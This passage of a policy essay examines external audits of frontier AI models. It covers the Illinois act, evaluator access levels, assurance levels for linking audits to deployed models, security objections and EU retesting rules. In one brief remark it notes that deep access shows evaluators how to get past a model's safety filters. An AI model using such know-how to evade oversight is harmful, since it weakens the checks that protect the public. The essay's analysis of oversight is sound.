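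The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text before final passage, gives auditors unredacted copies of the documents the company publishes. The company can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It can't make their payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

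Those provisions deal with bribery and shared ownership. They let the developer choose its auditor and decide whether to hire the same one next year, much as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The law's requirement to publish the report, with redactions, may restrain an auditor who would otherwise be lenient, because a court or regulator might later compare the report with what happened.

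An audit of procedures can still help with the version problem. The framework must explain how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. An auditor could pick ten updates at random and check whether the company applied its criteria to each.

### Access and assurance

None of these rules specifies exactly what an evaluator should be able to see. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to set a minimum. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluator is assessing. That wording leaves a good deal to negotiation, but the standard also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where these matter to the test.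 If customers can give a model extra training, evaluators should be able to as well.

Charnock and colleagues make the choices more concrete with three access levels:

- AL1 lets evaluators question the model through an API, read its reasoning, try several checkpoints and a version without refusals, and switch the filters on and off.
- AL2 adds extra training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities.
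- AL3 adds full access to the model's internal calculations and filters, and detailed information about its training data.

They match the levels to three standards of practice in the EU Code, with AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. Evaluators get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In January they thought developers could provide AL2, while no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 on a closed model. Comparing versions becomes much easier at AL2 because evaluators can see log-probabilities.

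Longer tests can make the version problem worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the version tested no longer represents the one released. To check for this, the evaluator could spend most of the period testing an early checkpoint, then use the last few days to repeat a random sample of the tests on the final one. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the evaluator would need to add a warning to the earlier results or rerun those tests.

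Access describes what the evaluator can use. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence a reader should place in the conclusion, and they include an explicit check that the audited model is the deployed one:

| Level | Typical length | Link to the deployed model | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's word | Already |
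| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Statistical signatures of the models | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring for changes | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading models and say the most advanced companies should reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-1 auditor can report that three weeks of testing found no dangerous ability, but would probably miss intentional concealment. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Their dates for reaching the two highest levels depended on investment starting quickly. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so they have some interest in demand for them, but this doesn't make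 the distinction between the levels less useful.

A high access level does not guarantee high assurance, because an evaluator could have AL3 access to a checkpoint that nobody outside the company will use.

### Objections about security and cost

Developers fear leaks more when evaluators have deeper access, and embedded assessments raise the same fear. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get past those filters, and log-probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

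Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers and provide the necessary tools through an API. They also suggest expiring accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, all of which other industries use. These measures should make most access reasonably safe, but a confidentiality agreement only allows punishment after a leak. If the leak reveals how to defeat biological safeguards, punishment may come too late, so it seems reasonable to give the deepest access only to a few evaluators with strong security.

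The security objection is much weaker for version checks. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful, attestation protects both sides' secrets, and evaluators may need only an ordinary account to compare answers. A developer that refuses to let evaluators study its filters could still let them record a fingerprint.

The tests themselves are a more serious burden. Company staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise, often just before a launch, and a longer test may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. But a company that volunteers can choose a cheap and convenient assessment, which weakens this argument.

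Industry commenters on drafts of the EU Code argued that outside tests should be voluntary because the AI Act allows either internal or external testing. They also argued that the Code should cover only the model, not the systems built around it. The final Code requires outside tests, with exceptions, and requires evaluators to match the tools and harness that users are expected to have. A rule limited to the model would have been simpler to follow, but it would have missed the effect of the harness.

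### Which rules require a retest

Only the EU Code clearly requires a new assessment after release, and only of developers that have signed it. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more computing per answer, a serious incident or a better test method. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

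For its most capable models, the signatory must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, counts as similarly safe or safer, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month. Outside evaluators should get free access to the most capable released version and to an equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days.

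The "similarly safe" exemption could remove many updates from outside testing. To qualify, a new version must bring no materially different danger, have no known difference likely to increase the risk materially, and score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks. The developer decides whether a version qualifies, and a low score saves it work, so it has an incentive to test the new version half-heartedly. The Code requires strong elicitation to prevent this. The reference model must also have gone through the full assessment or have been on sale before the Code appeared. This should stop small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, if the developer compares each update with the original reference model and not with the previous update.

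Illinois requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. The report summarises the company's own risk assessments and the extent of any outside involvement, so the developer could accurately report that no outsider took part. The annual audit would come too late for most updates. Article 92 allows the Commission to retest but does not require it, whereas EU countries must each year test a minimum number of cars already on the market. AEF-1 and the international network's guidance cover how to run an evaluation rather than when to repeat it.

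Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. A certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol might have listed the fingerprint of the July weights, the system prompt, the filters and the range of reasoning settings. It would have lapsed for ChatGPT on 6 August but stayed valid for Codex. Neither the EU Code nor the Illinois law requires such a fingerprint, so outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to announce changes that affect whether a report still applies.
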